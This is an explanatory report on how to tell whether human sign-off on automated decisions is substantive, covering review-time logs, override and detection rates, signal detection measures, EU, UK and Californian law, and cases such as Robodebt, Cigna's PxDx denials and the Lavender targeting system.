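# Checking whether human review of automated decisions is substantive: review time, case sampling, reviewer training and rotation

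## When is a human sign-off only a formality?

In human review of automated decisions, a computer system proposes a decision about a person, and a member of staff, the reviewer, must approve or change the proposal before it takes effect. Banks use this safeguard for credit applications, employers for job applications and dismissals, and public bodies for welfare payments and fraud checks. The proposal, called the system output, may be a score, a recommendation or a draft decision. The sign-off is the reviewer's recorded approval.

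A sign-off is weak evidence that human review worked as a safeguard, because a reviewer who read the whole file and one who clicked "approve" without looking can leave the same entry in the log. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking those notices, but many processed them without proper review, under internal targets that put volume ahead of accuracy, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

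### The counterfactual test

Human review is substantive when the reviewer examines the case and would change the output if the evidence called for it. If the reviewer would have left a wrong output unchanged, the review is perfunctory, or a rubber stamp.

Whether a sign-off is only a formality depends on what the reviewer would have done if the output had been wrong. Approvals alone don't show this, because most outputs of any usable system are right, and careful and careless reviewers both approve those. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision and frequently followed the tool. The EDPS paper presents this as a classic case of people deferring to a machine. It may have been one, but frequent agreement cannot establish that, because officers would also have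 agreed frequently with a tool that was usually right.

To pass the test, a reviewer needs the authority to change the output as well as the attention to spot mistakes. If a reviewer reads every page and sees the mistake but has no permission to correct it, the review fails because the reviewer would not have changed the output. The words "if the evidence called for it" also limit the test to mistakes that the evidence reveals. If a wrong date of birth entered the records years ago and nothing in the file contradicts it, a diligent reviewer will approve the wrong output, and the fault lies in what the organisation let the reviewer see.

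The EDPS uses a slightly different definition, in which oversight is "meaningful" when it is active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. Taken literally, this means that a reviewer who sees only correct outputs for a week provides no meaningful oversight, however closely they read, because they improve nothing. The counterfactual wording avoids this problem, but nobody can observe in a single case whether a review meets it.

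### Why reviewers stop examining

Regulators most often attribute token sign-off to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output, or to miss what it omits, despite evidence against it. This bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on a wrong output, for instance by refusing a loan as recommended although the payslips in the file show enough income. In an error of omission, the reviewer fails to act because the system raised no alarm, for instance by passing a suspicious claim that has a low fraud score. If an office sends its reviewers only flagged cases, they cannot correct the cases that the system wrongly left unflagged.

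The EDPS paper describes an experiment, published in *Radiology* in 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a category suggested by an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists were significantly less accurate, including the experienced ones. Adding an explanation to the output does not reliably help. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressant treatments, wrong recommendations with simple, easily read explanations made the choices less accurate. These experiments are good evidence that trained professionals can follow a wrong output, but both tested medical judgements, so they can't reliably be used to estimate how often a benefits officer does the same.

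Reviewers also become less attentive when errors are rare. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* that engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to monitor whether it is doing the job well. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver, whose task was to watch the road and intervene, was watching a television show on her phone. Unlike the safety driver, an office reviewer must act on every case before it can proceed, which helps. But that action may be a single click, and where wrong outputs are rare, a reviewer can go for days without seeing one.

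Workload can also make human sign-off a formality. In a 2019 study, Ben Wagner described social media moderators who typically had a few seconds to decide on each item an algorithm had flagged. He concluded that they were there partly to suggest human agency where very little existed. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) quotes him in the consultation draft of its guidance, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025).

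Lack of time and lack of authority often occur together. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help each person got. Client advisers could override the category. According to the EDPS paper, however, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An adviser in one of those offices could therefore have noticed that a job seeker was misclassified and still approved the category.

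Fear of blame can deter reviewers from overriding a system even when they have real authority to do so. A reviewer who approves a wrong output shares the blame, but a mistaken override is visibly the reviewer's own error. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft notes that harsh punishment for mistakes, or a strongly hierarchical culture, can make reviewers reluctant to contradict an algorithm even if they are formally free to.

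Loyalty to the employer's aims is a related pressure. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions, using one AI system built to reduce bias and another that was not. The participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. This comes close to directly failing the counterfactual test, because the reviewers did not change their behaviour when the output got worse.

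Reviewers can also err by trusting a system too little. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft uses the term "algorithmic aversion" for people's distrust of a system that is more accurate than they are. A reviewer with this bias looks independent because they change many outputs, but their changes make the decisions worse.

### The legal tests

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. There are exceptions, such as for certain contracts or when the person has given explicit consent. Because of the word "solely", a decision falls outside Article 22 if a human takes a real part in it, but not if the human's part is only a formality.

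European data protection authorities interpreted the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR in guidelines finalised in 2018. Under these guidelines, human oversight must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, and an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". These conditions overlap heavily with the counterfactual test, but they are easier to satisfy on paper, because a job description can confer authority and a certificate can attest competence without anyone having examined a case.

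Regulators press organisations on whether human review is meaningful. In 2025 the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax administration, answered criticism of how it selects people for checks. One concern of the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the tax administration had not yet been able to demonstrate that it did. The need to demonstrate intervention matters even for an organisation that believes its reviewers are doing their job. In a letter of 8 August 2025 on risk selection, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) required, among other things, that significant consequences for the person follow only after meaningful human intervention.

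Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override an output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements make substantive review possible, but meeting them does not show that a given reviewer is carrying it out.

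These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date is for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or credit, and the later one is for systems inside regulated products. Article 22 of the GDPR applies throughout.

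In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the old rule with a new Article 22A of the UK GDPR. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, published draft guidance on it on 31 March 2026. The guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), defines a decision as solely automated when "there is no meaningful human involvement" in it. It was still a consultation draft in June 2026, and the ICO intends it to inform a later statutory code of practice. Failing this test often has milder consequences than under the EU rule. A British organisation whose review turns out to be a formality may in many cases continue making decisions this way, but it must provide safeguards for the people affected, including information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the outcome.

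California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026 and operative from 1 July 2027, covers employers who use an automated decision system to help discipline or dismiss staff. The chaptered text, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on such a system for these decisions. An employer who relies on it "primarily" must direct a human to corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or witness interviews. The employer may not use the output for the decision if the employer cannot corroborate it or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

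A strength of the California wording is that an unsupported output does not stand, even if nobody has proved it wrong. Its weakness is that a person told to corroborate an output will naturally look for evidence that agrees with it, and a long personnel file usually contains some. The statute also leaves "solely" and "primarily" undefined, but its rule on proof may matter more than either word. Once a claimant has shown that the employer used an automated system for a disciplinary decision, the employer must demonstrate that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it met the corroboration and notice requirements. An employer whose only evidence is a column of sign-offs would struggle to do so.

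The GDPR, the AI Act and SB 947 do not set a general minimum review time or a required override rate, so an organisation has to decide what evidence would persuade a sceptical outsider that its human review is substantive.

### Two guides without binding force

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has gone further than most regulators towards describing that evidence. It consulted on a draft in March and April 2025, and respondents asked it, among other things, to clarify the document's legal status. The final guidance appeared on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). It consists of examples and questions under four headings: people, technology and design, process, and governance. In its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the authority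 offers the guidance as practical help and education. Digital Policy Alert's summary therefore overstates the guidance's force when it describes it as "mandating" and "requiring" measures such as monitoring override rates. The binding obligation is in the GDPR, and an organisation can meet it by other means.

The second guide is the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026. The EDPS wrote it for EU institutions that want to assess how mature their own oversight is, and explicitly says it is not a tool for formal compliance assessment. Its items include realistic time for review, sampling of decision logs, deliberately inserted anomalies, and rotation of operators across tasks. The checklist is a useful inventory of what a regulator considers good practice, but it offers no evidence that any item makes reviewers catch more errors.

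### Four outcomes and an example office

Judging review practices requires a precise definition of catching errors. A system output is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts it or changes it, so there are four possible outcomes.

Suppose an office's system makes 10,000 proposals a month, each to grant or refuse an application. Of these, 200 are wrong, meaning a competent official with all the relevant evidence would have decided the other way. Twenty reviewers handle 500 cases each. In one month, they correct 120 of the wrong proposals and change 98 that were right.

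| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output right | 9,702 (correct acceptance) | 98 (false override) | 9,800 |
| Output wrong | 80 (missed error) | 120 (corrected error) | 200 |
| Total | 9,782 | 218 | 10,000 |

Three rates follow from the table:

- The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct: 120 out of 200, or 60%.
- The false-override rate is the share of right outputs that reviewers wrongly change: 98 out of 9,800, or 1%.
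- The override rate is the share of all outputs that reviewers change: 218 out of 10,000, or 2.18%.

The override rate is a weighted mixture of the other two. With 2% of outputs wrong, it equals 0.02 times the detection rate plus 0.98 times the false-override rate. Because right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, even a small tendency to change right outputs weighs heavily. In the month above, the reviewers removed 120 errors and introduced 98, so the office ended with 178 wrong decisions where the unreviewed system would have made 200. Had the false-override rate been 1.3% instead of 1%, the reviewers would have introduced about 127 errors and left the office slightly worse off than with no review at all. (This counts every error equally. An office that regards a wrongful refusal as far worse than a wrongful grant would weight them differently.)

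If all twenty reviewers approve every decision without reading it, the detection rate and the false-override rate are both zero, and 98% of the final decisions are right. A manager who looked only at the accuracy of final decisions would notice little wrong.

A reviewer who handles 500 cases a month, or about 25 per working day, encounters only about ten wrong outputs in that time, one every two working days. Ten is an average, and one reviewer can easily get five while another gets fifteen, purely by chance.

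In the example, we know which 200 outputs are wrong, but no real office has that information. A real log shows how many outputs the reviewers accepted and how many they changed. Those totals form the bottom row of the table and are enough to calculate the override rate. To fill in the two rows above, someone has to establish independently what the right decision would have been in at least some of the cases.

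## What can the time spent on a review show?

Review time is the time between a reviewer opening a case and signing it off. An organisation can usually measure it even without knowing which system outputs were wrong, and it is easy to collect for every case. A very short review time can show that the reviewer did not examine the file, but even a long one does not establish that they would have changed a wrong output.

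### What the log records

A simple log records when a reviewer opens a case and when they click to approve or change the output. The time between the two can include time not spent on the review. A reviewer who opens a case at 11:58, goes to lunch and approves the output at 13:01 has a recorded review time of 63 minutes.

Opening several cases at once inflates the logged review time further. If a reviewer opens ten cases in separate browser tabs at 9:00 and approves them all at 9:10, the log records ten reviews of ten minutes each, a total of 100 minutes, though only ten minutes passed.

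When a reviewer approves a batch of cases with one click, the system records only one duration for the whole batch. An analyst can divide that duration by the number of cases, but the average doesn't show whether the reviewer gave each case equal attention or studied one and ignored the rest.

Some recorded times understate how long a review took, because reviewers print files, read attachments in another program, or discuss a case with a colleague before opening it. Someone who read a file on Monday, closed it undecided and approved it on Tuesday may have a final session of four seconds. Before drawing conclusions from a short time, an auditor should add up all of the reviewer's sessions on the case and ask whether the reviewer also worked on paper.

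An auditor can avoid the problems of lunch breaks and open tabs by dividing the reviewer's working time by the number of cases they signed off. This cruder calculation gives the longest average time they could have spent per case. In the example office, a reviewer who handles 25 cases in a working day of seven and a half hours has at most 18 minutes for each on average. That is ample time, so the result doesn't show whether the reviews were substantive. The calculation is informative when the number of sign-offs is very large.

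### The minimum reading time

Marc Brysbaert's *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?* (2019) pooled 190 studies and put the average adult's silent reading speed at 238 words a minute for English non-fiction. At that speed, a 600-word file takes about 150 seconds. Reading it in five seconds would require a speed of 7,200 words a minute, about thirty times the average, so a reviewer who signs it off that quickly did not read it unless they had done so earlier or elsewhere.

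Reviewers often don't need to read all 600 words, because much of a typical file is standard text that an experienced reviewer has seen thousands of times. If only 100 words are specific to the case, the minimum reading time drops to about 25 seconds. Some people also read much faster than average. An organisation that wants to use a minimum time as evidence against a reviewer should therefore assume a fast reader and count only the text that anyone would need to read to make the decision.

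The minimum review time also applies better to approvals than to overrides. In an example from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, but a reviewer might quickly notice that the employee had a dentist's appointment that day. A reviewer needs only one decisive fact to reject an output and can find it in seconds. Approving an output responsibly takes longer because the reviewer has to look at whatever might contradict it.

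Review times above the minimum provide much weaker evidence. A reviewer who signs off the same file after three minutes may have read it carefully, read half of it and answered an email, or waited because they knew the organisation checked for short times. They may also have read every word and still deferred to the output, as the radiologists in the mammogram experiment sometimes did.

The Dutch authority sets no standard review time. It writes in its draft that there is "no ideal time unit", because the time needed depends on the context, and that a decision with less far-reaching consequences may need less. It advises organisations to go through the process several times with reviewers, using synthetic data if necessary, to estimate how long a decision typically takes, and to do this before the system goes into use.

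Such trials are a sound basis for staffing. If attentive reviewers need six minutes per case and the daily target allows only four, the organisation has made substantive review impossible for much of the caseload. The trials are less suitable for setting a minimum review time, because many attentive reviewers work faster than the typical time. To set a minimum, an organisation would need the fastest times at which reviewers could still answer questions about the file's contents.

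### Why averages mislead

Suppose two reviewers each handle 500 cases a month, and every file has 600 words. Anna spends 15 seconds on 80% of her cases and 390 seconds on the rest. Ben spends 90 seconds on each. Both average 90 seconds:

0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 390 = 12 + 78 = 90

A report of averages would hide the difference between Anna and Ben. Anna approved 400 files at 2,400 words a minute and had ample time to read the other 100. Ben's pace of 400 words a minute is quick but possible for a fast reader who skips the standard text.

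Counting the reviews below a minimum time distinguishes Anna from Ben, but the result depends heavily on the minimum. If the minimum is 60 seconds, 80% of Anna's reviews fall below it and none of Ben's do. If it is 150 seconds, 80% of Anna's still fall below it, but all of Ben's do too, so Anna looks like the more careful reviewer. An organisation should therefore check whether its conclusions hold for other minimums before acting on them.

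Ben isn't necessarily the better reviewer, either. In the example office, each reviewer sees about ten wrong outputs a month. If the errors are spread evenly, eight of Anna's ten are among the files she barely looked at. But if she can tell at a glance which cases are risky, most of the errors may be among the 100 files she studied, and she might correct more of them than Ben does. Review times alone can't show which reviewer is better, because that depends on where the errors were.

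The EDPS checklist covers whether the organisation measures operators' average reaction time and gives them a maximum workload quota for each shift. The quota is useful because it limits how far the time available for each review can shrink. The average is a weak check on its own, but an organisation that has the data to calculate it can just as easily report, for each type of case, the median and the share of reviews below the minimum.

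### Why careful reviewers differ in speed

The most obvious reason review times differ is that some cases are harder than others. A routine renewal with one payslip takes less time than a contested claim with twelve attachments, so a reviewer who receives more contested claims will look slower. Changes in the mix of cases also distort comparisons over time. Suppose attentive reviewers need 40 seconds for a simple case and 240 for a contested one. If half the cases are contested, the average is 140 seconds. If the office then sends most contested cases to a specialist team, and 90% of the remaining cases are simple, the average falls to 60 seconds even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

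Automated sorting can have the same effect. Many systems decide the easiest cases without a person and send reviewers the rest, which makes the reviewers look slow. Others send reviewers groups of nearly identical cases, which makes them look fast. A change in the system's settings can therefore change review times suddenly.

Experienced reviewers are usually faster because they know which document to open first and what an ordinary one looks like, but boredom can also make them faster. Someone who has approved 5,000 similar outputs might take 20 seconds because they check the three facts that matter, or because they have stopped checking. An auditor who sees review times fall over a reviewer's first year cannot tell from the log whether expertise or boredom is the cause.

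A poor interface makes reviews longer without making them more thorough. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian passenger aircraft in 1988. The ship's screen did not show the aircraft's speed, so staff had to compare data manually and calculate in their heads, on scrap paper or on a calculator. If an office replaces such a screen with one that shows the relevant figures side by side, reviews should become faster and better.

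Hard cases take longer to review and also produce more mistakes, so a simple comparison of review times with outcomes may show that the slowest reviews were the least accurate, even if slow review does not cause errors.

### Lessons from educational testing

Test designers have faced a version of this problem for decades. A student taking a test that doesn't count towards a grade may click through the questions without reading them, and the score then measures effort as much as knowledge.

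In *Response Time Effort* (2005), Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong gave each test question a time threshold of three, five or ten seconds, depending on its length, and classed any faster answer as a rapid guess. A student's response time effort is the share of questions on which they took at least the threshold time. A student who guessed rapidly on 12 of 60 questions scores 48/60, or 0.8.

This calculation is easy to apply to human review. An organisation would set a time threshold for each type of case, based on how much text the reviewer must read, and report the share of each reviewer's sign-offs that took at least that long. With a 60-second threshold, Anna's share is 0.2 and Ben's is 1.

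Checking that the threshold is right is much harder. On a multiple-choice test with four options, blind guesses are correct about a quarter of the time, so researchers can confirm that answers faster than the threshold are no better than chance. In the example office, blind approval is right 98% of the time, so you can't tell from high accuracy among the fast sign-offs whether anyone read the files.

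The equivalent check has to use only wrong outputs. If sign-offs below the threshold are perfunctory, their detection rate should be close to zero. Suppose 10% of the office's 10,000 monthly reviews fall below the threshold and errors are spread evenly. Those reviews would include about 20 of the 200 wrong outputs. That is enough for a rough answer about the whole office after several months, but it is only about one a month per reviewer. Somebody also has to find those errors first. As a partial solution, the EDPS checklist recommends that organisations which deliberately insert anomalies should record the accuracy and speed of the response together.

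A threshold ignores differences between people who are all above it. Wim van der Linden's *A Lognormal Model for Response Times on Test Items* (2006) separates how fast a person works from how much time a question demands. In its basic form, for person j and question i,

ln(t) = β(i) − τ(j) + ε

where t is the response time, β(i) is the time intensity of the question, τ(j) is the person's speed, and ε is random variation whose size can differ between questions. The logarithm is there because response times have a long tail of slow answers, and because a fast person tends to save a proportion of the time rather than a fixed number of seconds.

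Applied to review, the model would compare each review time with the reviewer's normal time for that type of case. The simple and contested cases above have typical times of 40 and 240 seconds. A reviewer with a speed of 0.3 needs about 74% of the typical time, or 30 seconds for a simple case and 178 for a contested one. If this reviewer approves one of each in 20 seconds each, and the random variation has a standard deviation of 0.5, the time for the simple case is about 0.8 standard deviations below expectation, which is unremarkable. The time for the contested case is about 4.4 standard deviations below, so an auditor has good reason to look at the file.

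Most offices lack three conditions that a test provides. In a test, many people answer the same question, so analysts can estimate how demanding the question is separately from how fast the people are. In an office, usually only one reviewer sees each case. To make the same estimate, the organisation would have to group similar cases, predict their demands from features such as the number of documents, or give some cases to several reviewers. It would also have to assign cases at random within each group, because a reviewer who always received the easier ones would appear fast. Finally, the basic model assumes that a person works at a constant speed, which is doubtful over a whole shift, because attention may fall.

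Even with good data, the model can only find departures from usual practice. A reviewer who skims every file gets a high value for speed, so none of their sign-offs looks unusual. If the entire office skims, the estimated demands of the cases fall too. An organisation would therefore still need a minimum review time based on the contents of the file.

### Does less time cause more errors?

Experiments that change the available time avoid the problem that hard cases take longer. In a small experiment, Sokolovskaya and colleagues had five radiologists report CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, some at their normal speed and some at twice that speed (*The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors*, 2015). The radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 cases (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (about 27%) at the faster speed. Four of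 the five did worse at the faster speed.

This is fairly direct evidence that cutting the time causes misses, though it comes from a pilot study with only five radiologists. The effect may not be the same size in office work, because the radiologists had no system output to approve, and searching a scan for something unexpected differs from comparing a form with a payslip.

Patent examination is closer to administrative review. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman followed individual American examiners through promotions to higher pay grades. Examiners had about 19 hours per application on average, but they were given less time when they were promoted. They then scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents appeared to be of below-average quality.

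An American patent examiner must give a reason to refuse an application. Finding one takes time, so an examiner who is short of time is more likely to find nothing and grant the application. A reviewer of automated decisions is in a similar position if approving takes one click and overriding requires a written justification. However, the study is observational, and promotion brings other changes besides a smaller time allowance, including seniority and experience. The study also concerns hours per case, so it doesn't show whether two minutes is enough.

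Neither study involved automated advice. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues, tested whether people who get more time are less anchored to an AI system's prediction. In the first experiment, extra time weakened the anchoring. This supports giving reviewers more time, particularly for cases where the system is likely to be wrong. It doesn't show that a reviewer who happens to take longer is relying less on the system, since they may have a harder case.

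### Cigna and the 1.2 seconds

The best-known review time comes from the American health insurer Cigna. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that Cigna doctors had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's software, PxDx, checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on the list for the procedure claimed. If it isn't, the claim goes to a company doctor, called a medical director, who can sign off the denial.

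ProPublica took the average of 1.2 seconds per claim from internal company documents and does not explain how Cigna measured it. Former employees said the doctors signed off on denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said, which would be a fifth of a second per claim. The average may therefore be a batch time divided by the number of claims, in which case it does not show how much attention any particular claim received.

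The number of sign-offs provides a separate check. According to the monthly scorecards Cigna sent its medical directors, one of them denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she worked 40 days of eight hours each and did nothing else, she had at most 9.5 seconds per claim. If she worked twelve hours every day of both months, she had at most 21 seconds. This calculation doesn't depend on the 1.2-second figure, but it does depend on ProPublica having read the spreadsheet correctly. Former Cigna doctors said its numbers represented total denials, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about them.

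Cigna disputes the account. Its statement *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* says that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that 94% of the claims it checks are paid automatically, and that medical directors review the claims whose codes do not match. Becker's, an insurance industry news outlet, reported in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* that Cigna says doctors review each of these claims individually and receive no more than 50 at a time.

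Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied the paragraph containing the 1.2-second allegation. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company called the figure inaccurate but did not offer another. It argued there that its doctors could work efficiently because they relied on existing coverage policies, and that they reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, applicable policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

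That argument matters because it changes the minimum time a review needs. If the task is to confirm that a code is missing from a list the doctor knows by heart, a few seconds may be enough. If 50 claims have the same procedure and the same unsuitable diagnosis, one judgement could cover them all. But at an average pace, a person can read only about five words in 1.2 seconds. If the figure is accurate, the doctors can hardly have reviewed all that information claim by claim, even if the task was as narrow as Cigna describes.

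More time would not necessarily have corrected the errors either. One patient, Nick van Terheyden, had bone pain, and his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, and on appeal a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer then read the medical record and found the test justified. The relevant facts were in that record, so a doctor who studied only the two codes for three minutes would have had no better reason to approve the claim than one who glanced at them.

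The US District Court for the Eastern District of California has so far looked at the terms of the insurance plans, under which a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. Its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) held that Cigna could not read these terms as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It added that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly cannot even provide oversight. The court had to accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true at that stage of the lawsuit, so it made no finding about how long the doctors took.

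The court dismissed the plaintiffs' direct claim for unpaid benefits but let some of them pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) on extending deadlines. The parties proposed to finish questioning the company's representatives in mid-October and to have the plaintiffs apply for class certification by 29 October. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. The most useful evidence would be records showing when the doctor opened and submitted each batch, how many claims it contained, and whether the doctor opened anything else.

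### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

A second well-known figure has much weaker support. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. One source said that human personnel often served only as a "rubber stamp", and described normally spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male (passage reproduced by Longreads, 2024).

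Abraham relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, according to The Washington Times (2024), and the 20-second figure came from one of them. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their accounts. The figure is one officer's estimate of their own habits. Even if honest, it may be wrong by a factor of two, and it does not show how long other officers took.

The Israeli military disputes the description. In its response, quoted by The Conversation, it says analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the relevant definitions under international law. This is a rule that this officer may not have followed, even if others did, so the military's reply and the source's account can both be true. The quoted reply includes no review times.

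The content of the check matters more than its duration. According to the officers' account in Fortune, the military knew that Lavender was only 90% accurate in identifying militants, and its list reportedly included as many as 37,000 people at one point. If both figures are right, about 3,700 of those people were not militants. An officer who checks only whether a target is male can catch such an error when the person is a woman, but will approve every man the system wrongly marked. Spending two minutes on the same check instead of 20 seconds would not change that.

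## What do agreement and override rates show?

A log of review times usually also records what the reviewer did with each system output. An organisation can use it to calculate agreement and override rates. The agreement rate is the share of outputs that reviewers accepted, and the override rate is the remaining share, so the two contain the same information. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls counting rejected outputs "a simple method" of testing human intervention, and presents the result in its draft as a starting point for further investigation. The result can't support much more than that, because a low override rate can mean that the system is accurate or that the reviewers are inattentive.

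Suppose a system gets 0.5% of its outputs wrong, and the reviewers correct every error and never change a correct output. Their override rate is 0.5%. In another office, the system gets 2% wrong, and the reviewers correct only a quarter of the errors but also never change a correct output. Their override rate is also 0.5%.

### The example office, worked twice

The same problem arises when the system's accuracy is fixed. The two versions of the example office below differ only in their reviewers. In both, 200 of the month's 10,000 outputs are wrong, as before.

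| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs corrected | 160 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Correct outputs wrongly changed | 98 of 9,800 | 238 of 9,800 |
| Total overrides | 258 | 258 |
| Override rate | 2.58% | 2.58% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 10% |
| False-override rate | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Wrong final decisions | 138 | 418 |

In the first version, review reduces the number of wrong decisions from 200 to 138. In the second, it more than doubles them, even though the override rate is the same.

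Checking a few dozen overrides would distinguish the two versions, because 62% of the overrides are right in the first and only 8% in the second. But someone would have to work out the correct decision in each case, and the check would still not reveal the errors reviewers missed, because those are all among the outputs they accepted.

### When a low override rate is informative

If an organisation knows roughly how often its system is wrong, it can use the override rate to put an upper limit on the detection rate, because reviewers cannot correct more outputs than they change. If 2% of outputs are wrong and reviewers change 0.5%, they detect at most a quarter of the errors. The override rate does not set a lower limit, because all the overrides could be mistakes.

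The same reasoning applies to a reviewer who never overrides. If 2% of outputs are wrong at random, the chance that 500 cases include no wrong output is about 1 in 24,000. A reviewer who changes nothing in a month has therefore almost certainly received wrong outputs and corrected none of them. The reviewer may have been inattentive, but they may also have lacked the authority to override, or the file may not have contained the evidence they needed.

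The ceiling is only as accurate as the estimate of the system's error rate. Many organisations have an estimate from tests done before the system went into use, and it may be out of date.

### Sensitivity and response criterion

Signal detection theory treats a reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones separately from their willingness to override. It assumes that each case arouses some degree of suspicion and that the reviewer overrides when suspicion exceeds a threshold. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but some look ordinary, and some correct outputs look odd.

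Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong outputs and the average for correct ones, measured in standard deviations. A reviewer who cannot tell them apart has a sensitivity of zero. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A positive value means that the reviewer leans towards accepting outputs. If both kinds of output produce a normal distribution of suspicion with the same spread,

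d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-override rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-override rate)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.01) is −2.33.

In the first version of the office, d′ is 0.84 + 2.33 = 3.17 and c is 0.74. In the second, d′ is −1.28 + 1.97 = 0.69 and c is 1.63. Both groups lean towards accepting, but the first is much better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones.

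Leaning towards acceptance is sensible when correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. Suppose the reviewers in the first version keep their sensitivity of 3.17 but raise their threshold to a criterion of about 1.23, which minimises the total number of wrong decisions. They would then correct about 128 wrong outputs and wrongly change about 24 correct ones. Wrong final decisions would fall from 138 to 96, and the override rate would fall from 2.58% to about 1.5%. The override rate can therefore fall while decisions improve. An office that considers a missed error far worse than a false override might still prefer the old threshold, because with the new one reviewers would catch 64% of wrong outputs, down from 80%.

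By the same logic, a quota that makes reviewers override more often lowers their threshold without making them any better at recognising errors.

To calculate either number, an organisation needs the detection rate and the false-override rate, which it can measure only on cases where it knows the correct answer. It also needs many such cases. A reviewer who corrects seven of ten wrong outputs in a month could easily have corrected five or nine by luck, so a monthly sensitivity score for one person would mostly reflect chance.

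### Scoring good and bad advice separately

Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed a different pair of measures in 2023. In their set-up, a person first decides a case alone, then sees the system's advice and makes a final decision. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the advice, among those where their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their own answer, among those where it was right and the advice was wrong.

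Suppose a reviewer starts out wrong in 20 cases where the advice is right, and accepts the correction in 15. In ten other cases, the reviewer starts out right but the advice is wrong, and the reviewer rejects it in four. Relative AI reliance is 75% and relative self-reliance is 40%. A combined score of 63% (19 of 30) would hide the fact that the reviewer followed wrong advice in six of those ten cases.

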